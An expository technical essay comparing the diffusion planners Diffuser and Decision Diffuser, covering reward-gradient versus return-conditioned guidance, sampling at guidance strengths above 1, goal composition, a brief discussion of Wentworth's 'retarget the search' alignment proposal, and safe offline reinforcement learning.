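Decision Diffuser's other addition is *low-temperature sampling*. Where an ordinary sampling step has variance Σᵢ, it uses half of that, so the standard deviation of the jitter falls by about 29%. The published algorithm scales the variance of the starting noise by the same factor. The aim is to keep samples close to the most likely plans under the steered model, which Ajay and colleagues found to be the best behaviour in the data. They tested three variance factors on the medium-expert Hopper dataset:

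| Variance factor | D4RL score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104.3 ± 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 111.8 ± 1.6 |
| 1 | 107.1 ± 3.5 |

If the ± figures are standard errors, as in the paper's main results, removing all the randomness clearly hurts. The evidence that halving it helps is much weaker, because the gain over ordinary sampling is 4.7 points and the standard error of that difference is about 3.8. The experiment also covers only one dataset, on which every setting scores above 100.

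Reducing sampling noise may not help in general. Ho and Salimans report that doing so in image models gives blurry, low-quality pictures, which is one reason image researchers turned to guidance.

### The claim of implicit dynamic programming

*Dynamic programming* computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, which makes stitching possible. With recordings from A to B and from B to C, where only C is valuable, B gets a high value because it can lead to C, and A then gets one because it can lead to B. A return label counts only the reward earned in its own recording, so the label on the A-to-B recording doesn't reflect that C is reachable from B.

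Ajay and colleagues nevertheless hypothesise that guidance with low-temperature sampling performs dynamic programming implicitly. Their demonstration uses an open Maze2D arena in which the reward at each step is the negative distance to C. The dataset contains 500 trajectories from A to B and 500 from B to C, none longer than 50 steps. At test time the robot starts at A and must reach C as quickly as possible. A figure shows Decision Diffuser's trajectories making the trip in nearly straight lines. (The accompanying text describes them as going from A to B, but A to C seems to be meant.)

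The figure shows that the planner can join two kinds of recording, but it provides little evidence of why, because imitation alone could solve this task. Every recording that starts at A goes to B, and every one that starts at B goes to C, so a robot that follows the data and replans along the way never has to choose between a good route and a bad one. Guidance may have straightened the path, since trajectories that approach C sooner have higher returns, but Ajay and colleagues show no unguided plans for comparison and give no success rate.

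Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, ran two more telling experiments, though not with diffusion planners. In their easy dataset, as in the A-B-C maze, some recordings lead away from the start, and others lead from a place along that route to the goal. RvS, a network that chooses an action from the current state and a target return, did almost as well on this dataset as methods based on dynamic programming. The researchers then added recordings that leave the start in the wrong direction, and RvS failed. They conclude that in the easy case the network had joined the recordings by following the usual behaviour in the data, not because of the target return. TD3+BC, which does use dynamic programming, also struggled on the harder dataset, so using a value function does not guarantee success.

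The history a model conditions on also matters. Decision Transformer, which chooses actions from the target return and the full history so far, failed even on the easy dataset. No recording that began at the start turned toward the goal, so the network kept reproducing the recordings that matched its history. Decision Diffuser's history of 20 states could cause the same problem around B, but the robot gets through in the demonstration.

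The architecture and replanning might explain this. In *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) studied how diffusion planners join pieces of trajectories without dynamic programming. Joining is easier when the network relies mainly on nearby time steps and processes a movement the same way wherever it occurs in the plan. Frequent replanning also makes joining easier, and Decision Diffuser replans after every action.

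Clark and Shkurti also found that planners often fail to join parts of different training trajectories when they generate a whole plan at once and follow it to the end. In tasks such as mazes and block stacking, standard networks mostly produced plans whose parts had already occurred together in a single training trajectory. One of these networks was the *U-Net*, the convolutional design that Diffuser introduced to planning and Decision Diffuser adopted. Its designers describe it as working on nearby time steps, but Clark and Shkurti found that its predictions can depend on the entire plan. These findings seem to conflict with *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), which reports that Diffuser joins snippets of training trajectories into new plans. In both accounts, however, joining can come from the way a planner generates trajectories, without a target return.

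Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small example in which return conditioning in general can fail even with unlimited data. Half of the recordings that start at A go to a junction B, where they always take the wrong turn, and every recording from A earns 0. Other recordings start elsewhere, pass through B, take the correct turn and earn 1. The data therefore contains no example of earning 1 from A. If the robot requests a return of 0 at A, it reaches B only half the time, and it must then change its request to 1 to take the correct turn. So no choice of targets earns 1 more than half the time, unless the network happens to generalise well to a request for 1 at A. Decision Diffuser's fixed target of 1 is correct at B but depends on such generalisation at A.

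*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) therefore sets the target at every step to the highest return recorded from the current state. In the example, the target is 0 at A and 1 at B. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* instead does the joining within the diffusion model. It divides a long plan into overlapping chunks and generates each one to fit its neighbours.

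## What distribution each method samples from

In an appendix to the Decision Diffuser paper, Ajay and colleagues call return conditioning and guidance by the gradient of a Q-function "theoretically equivalent". This is true of the guidance formula but not of Diffuser and Decision Diffuser, because each planner applies the formula to a different event. If the planners were equivalent, both would aim to sample from the same distribution of plans, and one could outperform the other only by being easier to learn.

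### One formula and two events

Let y be something that may or may not be true of a plan. By Bayes' rule, both kinds of guidance add the same term to the score of the unguided model:

∇ log p(τ | y) = ∇ log p(τ) + ∇ log p(y | τ)

If the networks are perfect and y is the same, a separate network and the difference between two noise predictions give the same last term. In image generation, y is the same under both methods, for example the class "dog".

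In Diffuser, y is the event that every step of the plan was optimal. Janner and colleagues give this event the probability exp(J(τ)), so the added gradient is ∇J, or α∇J once the guidance strength is included. In Decision Diffuser, y is the event that the plan's return equals a chosen number. If the plan alone determines its return, that event has probability 1 for plans with exactly that return and 0 for all others. The two targets are therefore:

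- **Reward gradient:** p(τ) exp(αJ(τ)), the exponential tilt
- **Return conditioning at ω = 1:** p(τ), restricted to plans whose return is y

In practice, samplers only approximate the tilted distribution. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) derives each guided step as a Gaussian approximation to the exact one. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) gives the gradient that an exact sampler would need at each noise level. The two methods' target distributions would differ even with exact sampling.

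### Three plans with different returns

Suppose the unguided model produces only three plans, with returns of 0, 1 and 2 and frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. For α = 1, the tilt multiplies these frequencies by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives weights of 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing the weights by their sum, 1.22, gives the third column below.

| Return | Frequency in the data | Tilt, α = 1 | Tilt, α = 5 | Conditioned on 1 | Conditioned on 2 |
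|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |

The average return rises from 0.11 in the data to 0.32 at α = 1 and 1.94 at α = 5. With a small α, the planner still mostly produces the common, worthless plan. With a large α, tilting gives nearly the same distribution as conditioning on a return of 2, which may be why the two methods are easy to equate.

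Conditioning and tilting give different results when the request is for anything other than the best plan. Conditioning on a return of 1 produces the plan with that return every time. No value of α can do that, because any α that increases the weight of return 1 relative to return 0 increases the weight of return 2 even more. Under the tilt, the middle plan's share peaks at 32%, when α is about 2.25. Conditioning on a return of 3 is undefined, because no plan has that return and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The tilt avoids this problem because it doesn't use a target return.

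Rarity also affects the two targets differently. Suppose the frequency of the plan with return 2 falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the plan with return 1 gains the difference. At α = 5, the share of the plan with return 2 falls from 94% to 12%. Exact conditioning on 2 still produces that plan every time, although a trained network would struggle to learn this target because it would have seen very few examples of the plan.

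Neither method changes the relative frequencies of plans with equal returns. If one route to a return of 2 is three times as common as another in the data, it remains three times as common under either target distribution. The tilted and conditional distributions therefore differ only in how they spread probability over returns.

### A continuous range of plans

Now let a plan be a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let its return be x. The tilt multiplies the density exp(−x²/2) by exp(αx), and completing the square gives

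exp(−x²/2 + αx) ∝ exp(−(x − α)²/2)

This is a Gaussian with mean α and variance 1, so increasing α raises the mean without limit. At α = 5, the typical plan is five standard deviations above the average recording, where there is almost no data.

The tilted distribution also maximises the expected return minus a penalty, a result that Frans and colleagues recall for policies. The penalty is 1/α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution has moved from the recorded behaviour. In the Gaussian example, moving the mean to m gives an expected return of m and a penalty of m²/(2α), so the best choice is m = α. The strength α therefore sets how heavily leaving the data is penalised, and the return that the planner targets depends on that penalty.

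For return conditioning, suppose the label is y = x plus Gaussian noise with variance s². The noise stands for whatever affects the return but isn't settled by the plan, including chance outcomes. Raising the probability of the label to the power ω gives

p(x) p(y | x)^ω ∝ exp(−x²/2 − ω(y − x)²/(2s²))

This distribution is a Gaussian with mean ωy/(ω + s²) and variance s²/(ω + s²). If y = 2 and s² = 1/3, the mean is 1.50 at ω = 1, 1.80 at ω = 3 and 1.98 at ω = 30. As ω increases, the mean approaches the requested return of 2 but never exceeds it, and the variance shrinks toward zero.

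α sets how strongly guidance pushes plans toward higher return, while y sets a target return. Increasing ω enforces that target more strictly but doesn't raise it, so requesting a higher return from this planner requires changing y.

### Where the two methods meet

The equivalence becomes exact if a classifier-free planner uses Diffuser's event as its label. In the three-plan example, subtracting 2 from every return leaves none positive, so each recording can be labelled "optimal" with probability exp(−2) = 0.14, exp(−1) = 0.37 or 1, according to its return. Conditioning on "optimal" then gives 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, the same probabilities as the tilt with α = 1. Raising the label's probability to the power 5 gives the tilt with α = 5. For the single-action policies of Frans and colleagues, the target is also a tilt if the probability of the "good" label rises exponentially with advantage.

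It is also possible to keep the numerical label and choose the number at random. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) does this for a model that predicts game actions from a target return. The model first predicts how likely each return R is. The procedure multiplies that probability by exp(κR), where κ plays the role of α, draws a target from the result and then draws an action for that target. Applied to whole plans, this reproduces the tilt:

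Σ_y p(y) exp(κy) p(τ | y) = p(τ) exp(κR(τ))

In the example with κ = 1, the planner would request a return of 0 in 74% of cases, 1 in 20% and 2 in 6%. A tilt is therefore a mixture of return-conditioned planners. Drawing the target with these probabilities never requests a return to which the model assigns zero probability. Decision Diffuser fixes the target at 1 on its rescaled labels, which puts all the weight on the highest recorded return. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) points out that drawing the target at random this way assumes a particular distribution of expert returns, which has to match the real one.

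### Changing the units of reward

The tilt depends on the reward function's units, which are often arbitrary. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling α. Other changes to the rewards can shift the balance between plans more unevenly, even when they preserve the plans' order. For example, changing the three returns to 0, 1 and 4 raises the best plan's share from 6% to 32% at α = 1.

Neither change affects an exact conditional model. For example, when returns are non-negative, "return equals 2" and "squared return equals 4" pick out the same plans. Any one-to-one relabelling of returns leaves the conditional distribution unchanged, as long as the planner relabels its target return in the same way. The same holds for every ω, because relabelling changes neither the labelled prediction nor the unlabelled one.

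This invariance is useful when only the order of the outcomes is trustworthy, but it discards information when the sizes of the rewards are also meaningful. Under the tilt, a plan that earns ten times as much as another gets much more weight than one that earns slightly more, whereas conditioning on a single return doesn't use the size of the difference. With a trained network the invariance is only approximate, because the spacing of the labels affects how the network interpolates between them. Rescaling returns to a range of 0 to 1, as Decision Diffuser does, could squeeze most recordings into a narrow band if one has an exceptionally high return.

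Dividing returns by their range gives a tilt part of this invariance. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* uses exp(κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low)), where R_low and R_high are bounds on the return. Doubling all rewards then has no effect, but squaring them still does.

### What a strength above 1 samples

At any one noise level, Decision Diffuser's combined score is the score of p(τⁱ) p(y | τⁱ)^ω. However, the finished plans do not, in general, follow p(τ) p(y | τ)^ω, the *powered distribution*. Frans and colleagues interpret guidance as sampling from this distribution, though they list exact sampling from it among their idealised assumptions.

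Their own experiments point to the problem, because changing the guidance strength improved performance when it should have had no effect. They label an action 1 if its advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the powered distribution is the same at every positive strength. The same puzzle arises for return conditioning when a plan determines its return. With the three plans, conditioning on a return of 2 should produce the best one at any ω above zero.

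The explanation is that a clean plan either has the requested return or doesn't, while a noisy plan could have come from either kind. In the earlier example of a robot that ends up on the left or the right, the noisy position of 0.3 had a 64% chance of coming from the right, and raising 0.64 to a power does change the sampler's direction. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) make the general point in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that raising a distribution to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order. Standard diffusion sampling works because its scores belong to progressively noisier versions of one clean distribution, a condition that guided scores don't meet.

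They prove the mismatch with Gaussians. The unguided distribution has variance 2, the conditional one has variance 1, and both have mean 0. They compare the usual sampler, which adds jitter at each step, with a deterministic one called DDIM, whose only randomness is the starting noise. Without guidance, the two samplers give the same distribution. With guidance, the variances are:

- **Powered distribution:** 2/(ω + 1)
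- **Sampler with jitter:** (2 − 2^(2−2ω))/(2ω − 1)
- **Deterministic sampler:** 2^(1−ω)

At ω = 3, these are 0.50, 0.39 and 0.25. Both samplers produce less variety than the powered distribution, and the gap widens with ω.

The mean can also be wrong. The results below come from solving the same equations for the earlier example, with a requested return of 2 and s² = 1/3. They assume perfect noise predictions and very small sampling steps.

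| ω | Powered distribution | Sampler with jitter | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean 1.50, variance 0.25 | mean 1.50, variance 0.25 | mean 1.50, variance 0.25 |
| 1.8 | mean 1.69, variance 0.16 | mean 1.84, variance 0.12 | mean 2.00, variance 0.08 |
| 3 | mean 1.80, variance 0.10 | mean 1.97, variance 0.07 | mean 2.25, variance 0.02 |

The deterministic sampler passes the requested return, although the powered distribution never does, because a noisy plan must be extreme to be good evidence of a high return. At σᵢ = 0.8, a clean position of 2 shrinks to 1.2. But most noisy positions as large as 1.2 come from ordinary plans with large noise added, so the best estimate of the clean position is only 0.6 times the noisy one. The label's gradient therefore keeps pushing until the noisy position reaches 2/0.6 = 3.3. The rest of the process compensates exactly when ω is 1, but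 may not when ω is higher.

In this example, the sampler with jitter stays below 2 at every strength. Decision Diffuser uses this kind of sampler with half the jitter variance, which would halve the variances in the middle column and leave the means unchanged.

Bradley and Nakkiran also describe the sampler with jitter. In the limit of small steps, each guided step combines a deterministic denoising step for the plain conditional distribution with a step of Langevin dynamics toward the powered distribution at the current noise level. The powered distribution has exponent 2ω − 1, which is 1.8 for ω = 1.4. A single Langevin step isn't enough to reach it before the noise level changes, so the final plans follow neither distribution exactly.

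### How far the samples can drift

For deterministic sampling, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive a formula for what the sampler does produce. It is the powered distribution multiplied by

exp(−½ ω(ω − 1) ∫ g² ‖∇ log p(τⁱ | y) − ∇ log p(τⁱ)‖² di)

The integral follows the sampler's path to a plan, and g² is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. For ω above 1, the factor penalises plans whose paths cross regions where the labelled and unlabelled scores disagree strongly. The factor equals 1 when ω is 0 or 1. It also has no effect when the gap between the scores is the same at every position, because every plan then receives the same penalty. This is true of the tilted Gaussian with mean α, so amplifying its shift by ω gives a mean of exactly ωα.

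Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points around a circle. The unguided distribution gave all ten the same probability, while the conditional one gave four neighbouring points twice as much probability as each of the other six. The powered distribution gives those four points equal probability at every guidance strength ω, but the sampler produced some of them more often than others. At ω = 3, the least common of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common. At ω = 9, it appeared only 10% as often, and the two points at the ends of the group, next to less likely points, were rarely sampled. The formula predicted the full distribution to within about two percentage points of total probability.

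If the points were routes with equal returns, strong guidance would nearly eliminate some good routes because of the routes next to them. The claim that neither method changes the relative frequencies of equally good plans therefore holds for the exact targets, but not for a guided sampler with ω above 1. Jiang and Ma largely fixed the imbalance by varying ω during sampling, which raised the ratio from 10% to 81% at an average strength of 9.

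The problem also occurs in models that don't use Gaussian noise. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) studies models that corrupt data by hiding symbols. Their samples deviate from the powered distribution at every guidance strength above plain conditioning, though only slightly when the guidance is weak.

Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that the error can disappear in high dimensions. When they guide samples toward one of two Gaussian clusters in 2 dimensions, guidance pushes the samples too far and narrows their spread, but in 200 dimensions the effect is practically absent. Early in sampling, guidance helps move a sample toward the right cluster. Once the sample's cluster is settled, the other cluster no longer affects the unlabelled prediction, so the labelled and unlabelled predictions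 agree and guidance has no further effect. The remaining steps generate the details correctly.

Users of Decision Diffuser can rely on this result only if the clusters are well separated, even though a plan with 100 states has hundreds of dimensions. The clusters may be well separated in a maze where one corridor leads to the goal and another doesn't. Running doesn't fit this condition well, because a slightly faster stride earns a slightly higher return and there is no clear boundary at which guidance would switch off. In the Gaussian example above, adding any number of independent dimensions that don't affect the return leaves every entry in the table unchanged.

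The sampled distribution also depends on the quality of the unlabelled prediction. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assume a crude unlabelled model that blurs separate clusters into one Gaussian. Guidance then keeps acting on a sample that has settled in a cluster, because the unlabelled prediction doesn't reflect that cluster. They find an exact solution in which guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall average by ω and concentrates the samples around the sample generated from zero starting noise. In their one-dimensional example, the labelled clusters are at −3 and +3, and the unlabelled model is a Gaussian centred at 0. By their formula, the typical sample moves out to about ±4 at ω = 1.4 and ±8 at ω = 3.

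By contrast, when the robot ended up on the left or right, the overshoot vanished by the end of sampling because the unlabelled model had learned both destinations. Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on image models but not on planners. They found both effects, and the concentration remained limited even at high guidance strengths. Decision Diffuser drops the label in only a quarter of its training examples, so its unlabelled predictions may be cruder than its labelled ones, but how much cruder is unknown.

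Learning errors may also explain why a guidance strength ω above 1 helps. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution in which one cluster held about half the probability and eleven others shared the rest. The network learned accurate scores near the large cluster and poor ones elsewhere. Guidance reduced the damage from these errors by concentrating samples around the large cluster. This fits the earlier point that the "pollution" Ajay and colleagues describe must come from imperfect learning. If reducing the damage from learning errors is the main benefit of a higher ω in planning, the best ω should fall toward 1 as the networks improve. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that better unlabelled models may similarly reduce the benefits of guidance for images.

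## Where the goal is stored and how it can be changed

Suppose the owner of the maze robot wants it to collect coins instead of heading for the exit. With Diffuser, the owner computes the coin return of each recording, trains a new return predictor on those returns and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. If a differentiable formula can score a plan for coins, the owner can use it instead of training a new predictor.

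With Decision Diffuser, the owner relabels the recordings in the same way but then has to retrain the diffusion model. Its return input is only a number between 0 and 1, and during training the network learned to associate high numbers with reaching the exit. The owner can change the number to request a better or worse run to the exit, but not to request coins.

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) says that classifier-free guidance loses modularity. A predictor usually takes much less compute to train than a diffusion model, so it makes sense to train the diffusion model once and attach predictors to it. With classifier-free guidance, developers must instead know which labels they will need before they train the diffusion model.

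A separate return predictor is also easier to inspect. It scores each plan, so two plans can be compared by subtracting their scores. Decision Diffuser's network outputs only directions in which to change a noisy plan. To compare two plans, someone would have to add up the effect of the return label along a path from one to the other. The answer could depend on the path, because the difference between the network's outputs with and without the label is generally not the gradient of any function.

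### Changing goals with one trained Diffuser

Janner and colleagues tested whether one trained model could serve several goals. Only some of their tests used a guiding function:

| Task | How the planner received its goal | Diffuser | Best offline baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi2D | Fixed first and last states | 129.4 | 16.9 (IQL) |
| Stack blocks as high as possible | No guide | 58.7 | 24.4 (CQL) |
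| Stack blocks in a given order | Two guiding functions | 45.6 | 0 |
| Rearrange blocks to match a given layout | Two guiding functions | 58.9 | 0 |

Multi2D is Maze2D with a new random goal in every episode. Diffuser needed no retraining, because the planner only has to write a different position into the plan's last state. Its average score was slightly higher than the 119.5 it got with a single goal. Janner and colleagues retrained IQL, an offline method that learns a value function, to take the goal as an input, using positions reached later in each recording as training goals. Its average fell from 47.0 with a single goal to 16.9 with varying goals.

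The result shows that a model of whole trajectories can be used to plan for many destinations, but like the Maze2D scores, it doesn't test reward gradients. Any trajectory diffusion model lets a planner overwrite the last state, including one that also takes a return as input.

In the block-stacking tests, Janner and colleagues trained one Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations from an automated task planner, then changed only the guiding functions between tasks. One function is a classifier that recognises whether block A is on block B. The other is a formula that rewards contact between the robot arm and block A during the first 64 steps. Diffuser scored 45.6 and 58.9 on the two tasks, well below the 100 that means a perfectly executed stack. Still, CQL and BCQ, two offline methods retrained to take the goal as an input, scored 0 on both.

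The classifier learned from the same demonstrations as the diffusion model, so the tests show that new guides can select among arrangements of the movements in those demonstrations, but not that a guide can produce a new kind of movement.

### Combining goals

A planner can add the gradients of several rewards, as Huang and colleagues' planner does, and change their weights from one plan to the next. Suppose each predictor perfectly learns the average return of the clean plans that a noisy plan could have come from. Adding two predictors' outputs then gives the same result as training one predictor on the summed reward, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so adding their gradients introduces no error beyond what a single predictor already has.

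Decision Diffuser combines labels instead. For these experiments, Ajay and colleagues replaced the return with a label for a constraint or a skill. Each recording has one label, but at test time the planner can use several, y₁ to yₙ:

ε̂ = ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i) + ω Σₖ [ε_θ(τⁱ, yₖ, i) − ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i)]

Adding the bracketed terms, one for each label, corresponds to multiplying the labels' probabilities, which steers the planner toward plans that satisfy all the labels (a logical AND).

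The simplest demonstration uses a robot that moves in a plane. Some of its recorded trajectories end inside a circle of radius 1, others end outside a circle of radius 0.7, and each group has its own label. When the planner was conditioned on one label, every generated trajectory satisfied the constraint. When it was conditioned on both, 91.3% ended in the ring between the circles. If the first group's endpoints were spread evenly over the larger circle, trajectories imitating that group would end in the ring 51% of the time. The paper doesn't give the actual spread, but combining the labels probably does more than imitate one group.

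In block stacking, each label specifies that one block must be higher than another. Decision Diffuser satisfied a single constraint in 58.0% of stacking runs and 62.7% of rearrangement runs, compared with 45.6% and 58.9% for Diffuser. With several constraints, such as block i above j and j above k, it succeeded in 60.3% of stacking runs and 67.2% of rearrangement runs. Combining constraints therefore did not visibly lower its success rate, though Ajay and colleagues report no Diffuser result for this case.

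The paper says that it provided no demonstrations for the combinations. However, its appendix says that the demonstrations stack four blocks into a tower, which fixes the order of all six pairs of blocks. If the order varied between demonstrations, many of them already satisfied the combined request, and only the combination of labels was new.

Combining gaits takes the planner further beyond its training data. Ajay and colleagues trained it on demonstrations of a four-legged robot bounding, pacing and trotting, with 2,500 of each, then requested bounding and pacing together. A separate classifier labeled the gait at each time step of 1,000 generated trajectories. According to the paper's table, the robot bounded 60.1% of the time and paced 38.5%. The paper's text swaps these figures, but the table is more likely to be right because its rows for single gaits match its column headings.

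When asked for both bounding and pacing, the robot switched between the two gaits during a run. Meeting the request exactly was impossible, because each label described a whole recording and no run can be entirely both. The planner may have compromised because its network mostly corrects nearby time steps, so different parts of the plan could follow different labels. The method only worked when the network's predictions for the two labels were added together. Feeding the network the sum of the labels produced no recognisable gait. Other impossible requests led to incoherent behaviour.

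Subtracting a label's guidance term instead of adding it steers sampling away from that label, which gives a version of NOT. Ajay and colleagues demonstrate this with "block i above block j, and not block j above block i". The second condition follows from the first, so the example shows that subtraction does no harm, but it doesn't show that subtraction can exclude anything on its own.

The method can't express OR. If p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities of plans under two labels, the score of an equal mixture is

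∇ log(p₁ + p₂) = (p₁ ∇ log p₁ + p₂ ∇ log p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

The planner should mostly follow the first label where p₁ is larger and the second where p₂ is larger. Decision Diffuser's network supplies the two gradients but not the densities needed to weight them. Du and colleagues solve this for images with a network that outputs an unnormalised log-density, which they differentiate to get the score.

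Return predictors don't have this limitation because they output numbers, which can be combined. To seek either coins or the exit, a planner could follow the gradient of log(exp(αJ₁) + exp(αJ₂)), which gives more weight to whichever goal the current plan serves better. Neither Janner and colleagues nor Ajay and colleagues test such a planner.

### Why adding scores is inexact

Ajay and colleagues' rule assumes that the labels are independent given the noisy plan. They are independent given a clean plan that determines whether each constraint holds, but adding noise removes this property.

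For example, suppose a plan is a single number, and three equally common recordings end at 0, 1 and 5. Label A applies to 0 and 1, and label B applies to 1 and 5, so only 1 satisfies both. At the highest noise level, the plan contains almost no information about which recording it came from. Each prediction then points to the average of the recordings it covers, which is 0.5 for A, 3 for B and 2 with no label. With ω = 1, the combination rule gives

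2 + (0.5 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 1.5

instead of 1. The labels aren't independent here, because each has a probability of 2/3 but the two occur together with a probability of 1/3 rather than 4/9.

In this example, the error disappears as the noise falls because each label completely rules out one of the wrong endings. When constraints are softer or the network is imperfect, early errors can affect the finished plan. Du and colleagues explain that the error generally arises because multiplying distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first. Guidance strengths above 1 miss the powered distribution for the same reason.

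Their remedy is to take several correcting steps at each noise level before moving to the next, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a target distribution through repeated random moves. They tested it by having a model trained to place one object in an image place up to five, using the same combination rule as Decision Diffuser. With five objects, ordinary sampling put all of them in the right place in 57.4% of images. The correction raised this to 62.3% with the same kind of network and to 72.7% with one that outputs a log-density.

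Classifier guidance improved much more: the share of guided images recognised as the requested class rose from 18.6% with ordinary sampling to 89.9% with correction. Using more ordinary steps did not close the gap in two-dimensional tests. The corrections can make sampling five times slower, a serious drawback for a planner that samples a new plan before every action. Neither Diffuser's nor Decision Diffuser's published algorithm includes these corrections.

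### Preferences in the unguided model

The block-stacking score of 58.7 came from a planner without a guide. It built towers because the demonstrations build towers, so the diffusion model's weights already contained a goal. Similarly, unguided sampling accounted for most of the score of Lu and colleagues' guided planner on the Adroit hand tasks.

Writing Diffuser's target as a single exponential makes the two sources of preference explicit:

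p(τ) exp(αJ(τ)) = exp(log p(τ) + αJ(τ))

The log-probability of a plan acts like an extra reward for whatever was common in the recordings. Suppose the demonstrators turned left at a junction in 90% of the recordings because they were fetching something there. The owner then installs a guide that gives 1 for turning right and 0 for turning left. With α = 1, the planner still turns right only 23% of the time. If the recordings had been evenly split, the same guide would have made it turn right 73% of the time.

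A larger α can overcome the tendency the planner learned from its training data. In this example, the planner turns right 90% of the time when α is about 4.4, but stronger guidance also makes it more vulnerable to errors in the predictor. Even with exact return conditioning, the relative probabilities of plans with equal returns would still depend on the training data.

This also limits what someone can learn by inspecting the return predictor. The predictor gives αJ, but the planner's overall preference between two plans also depends on log p, and an ordinary diffusion network gives only the gradient of log p. A network like Du and colleagues', which outputs a log-density up to a constant, would give the difference in log p between the two plans, but would need about twice the memory and computation.

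Nor is there a unique way to divide the objective between the two parts. For any function K of a plan,

p(τ) exp(αJ(τ)) = [p(τ) exp(αK(τ))] exp(α(J(τ) − K(τ)))

A planner could therefore have K built into its diffusion model and use J − K as its guide, yet still target exactly the same plans. Huang and colleagues moved part of a goal into the model this way when they retrained their four-legged robot's diffusion model on its highest-return runs.

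*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a way to move preferences out of a diffusion model's weights and into a separate reward network. The method trains the network so that its gradient matches the difference between the outputs of a base diffusion model and an expert one. The resulting reward function is *relative*. It captures what distinguishes the expert from the base model, but any preference the two share cancels out.

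Experiments that swap guides between diffusion models need to account for any reward information in the models themselves. In *Modular Diffusion Policy Training*, Chen and Fleming (2025) exchanged the value networks of two diffusion policies, DQL and IDQL, without further training. Both combinations scored about 0.82, close to the original DQL's 0.83. However, DQL trains its diffusion model partly to choose high-value actions, so that model's score with the new guide doesn't depend entirely on the guide. The combination with IDQL's model is better evidence of the guide's effect, because that model learns only by imitation.

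Both value networks were trained for the same reward, and Chen and Fleming leave new rewards to future work. They also report that their method, which trains the guide first, did little to improve planners such as Diffuser, whose return predictions were imprecise.

### Retargeting a search

A proposal from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals, relies on a similar separation. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) assumes that a trained AI contains a general search process that can work toward different goals and an internal concept that corresponds to the goal its designers want. Researchers would find both inside the network, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doubts that the method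 is robust enough for a superintelligence.

Diffuser is an unusually easy case because its designers already know where the replaceable guide is, but replacing it leaves the preferences in the diffusion model unchanged. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah raises the related objection that a realistic system can consider only a tiny fraction of possible plans, so much depends on which plans it generates. Another commenter gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose shortcuts are specialised for winning. If someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, many of those shortcuts would be useless.

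Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination.

In Diffuser's maze experiments, the training recordings run between random places, so the model learns how to get around without favouring a particular destination, and changing the goal is easy. The demonstrations in its block experiments all build towers, so the model favours towers even without a guide. How easily a planner can change goals therefore depends on the variety of its training data as well as on whether the goal has its own network.

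A simple test for Diffuser is to switch off the guide and see what the planner still does. Any consistent preference that remains is part of the objective and would survive a change of guide. The comparison with Wentworth's proposal is limited, because he describes a search process that emerges during training, whereas Diffuser's designers built its sampling loop by hand. But the example shows that finding a replaceable goal does not prove that it is the whole objective.

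### Safety limits and rewards in separate places

Some planners deliberately hold two goals in two places. In offline *safe* reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the total cost C(τ) must stay within a limit b. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*, make the limit a condition and the reward a gradient. They compare the target of their planner, TCDP, with those of two other diffusion planners:

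| Planner | Target distribution | What needs adjusting for a new limit |
|---|---|---|
| TREBI | p(τ) exp(β(R(τ) − nC(τ))) | The weight n on cost |
| CDD | p(τ), given cost b and return r_b | The highest achievable return r_b at that cost |
| TCDP | p(τ given C(τ) ≤ b) exp(βR(τ)) | Only b |

Here β is the strength of the reward gradient. TREBI can trade safety for reward. With n = 2, for example, 10 extra units of reward make up for 5 extra units of cost. TCDP's target excludes every plan that exceeds the limit, however high its reward, so the reward only affects the choice among the remaining plans. Unlike CDD, TCDP doesn't require knowing in advance what return is achievable within each limit.

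Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of target for their planner, SDGD. They note that a hard limit has no useful gradient, because a plan is either within the limit or not. A planner could instead follow the gradient of a learned cost predictor, but they found that the predictions correlated weakly with the true cost on noisy plans.

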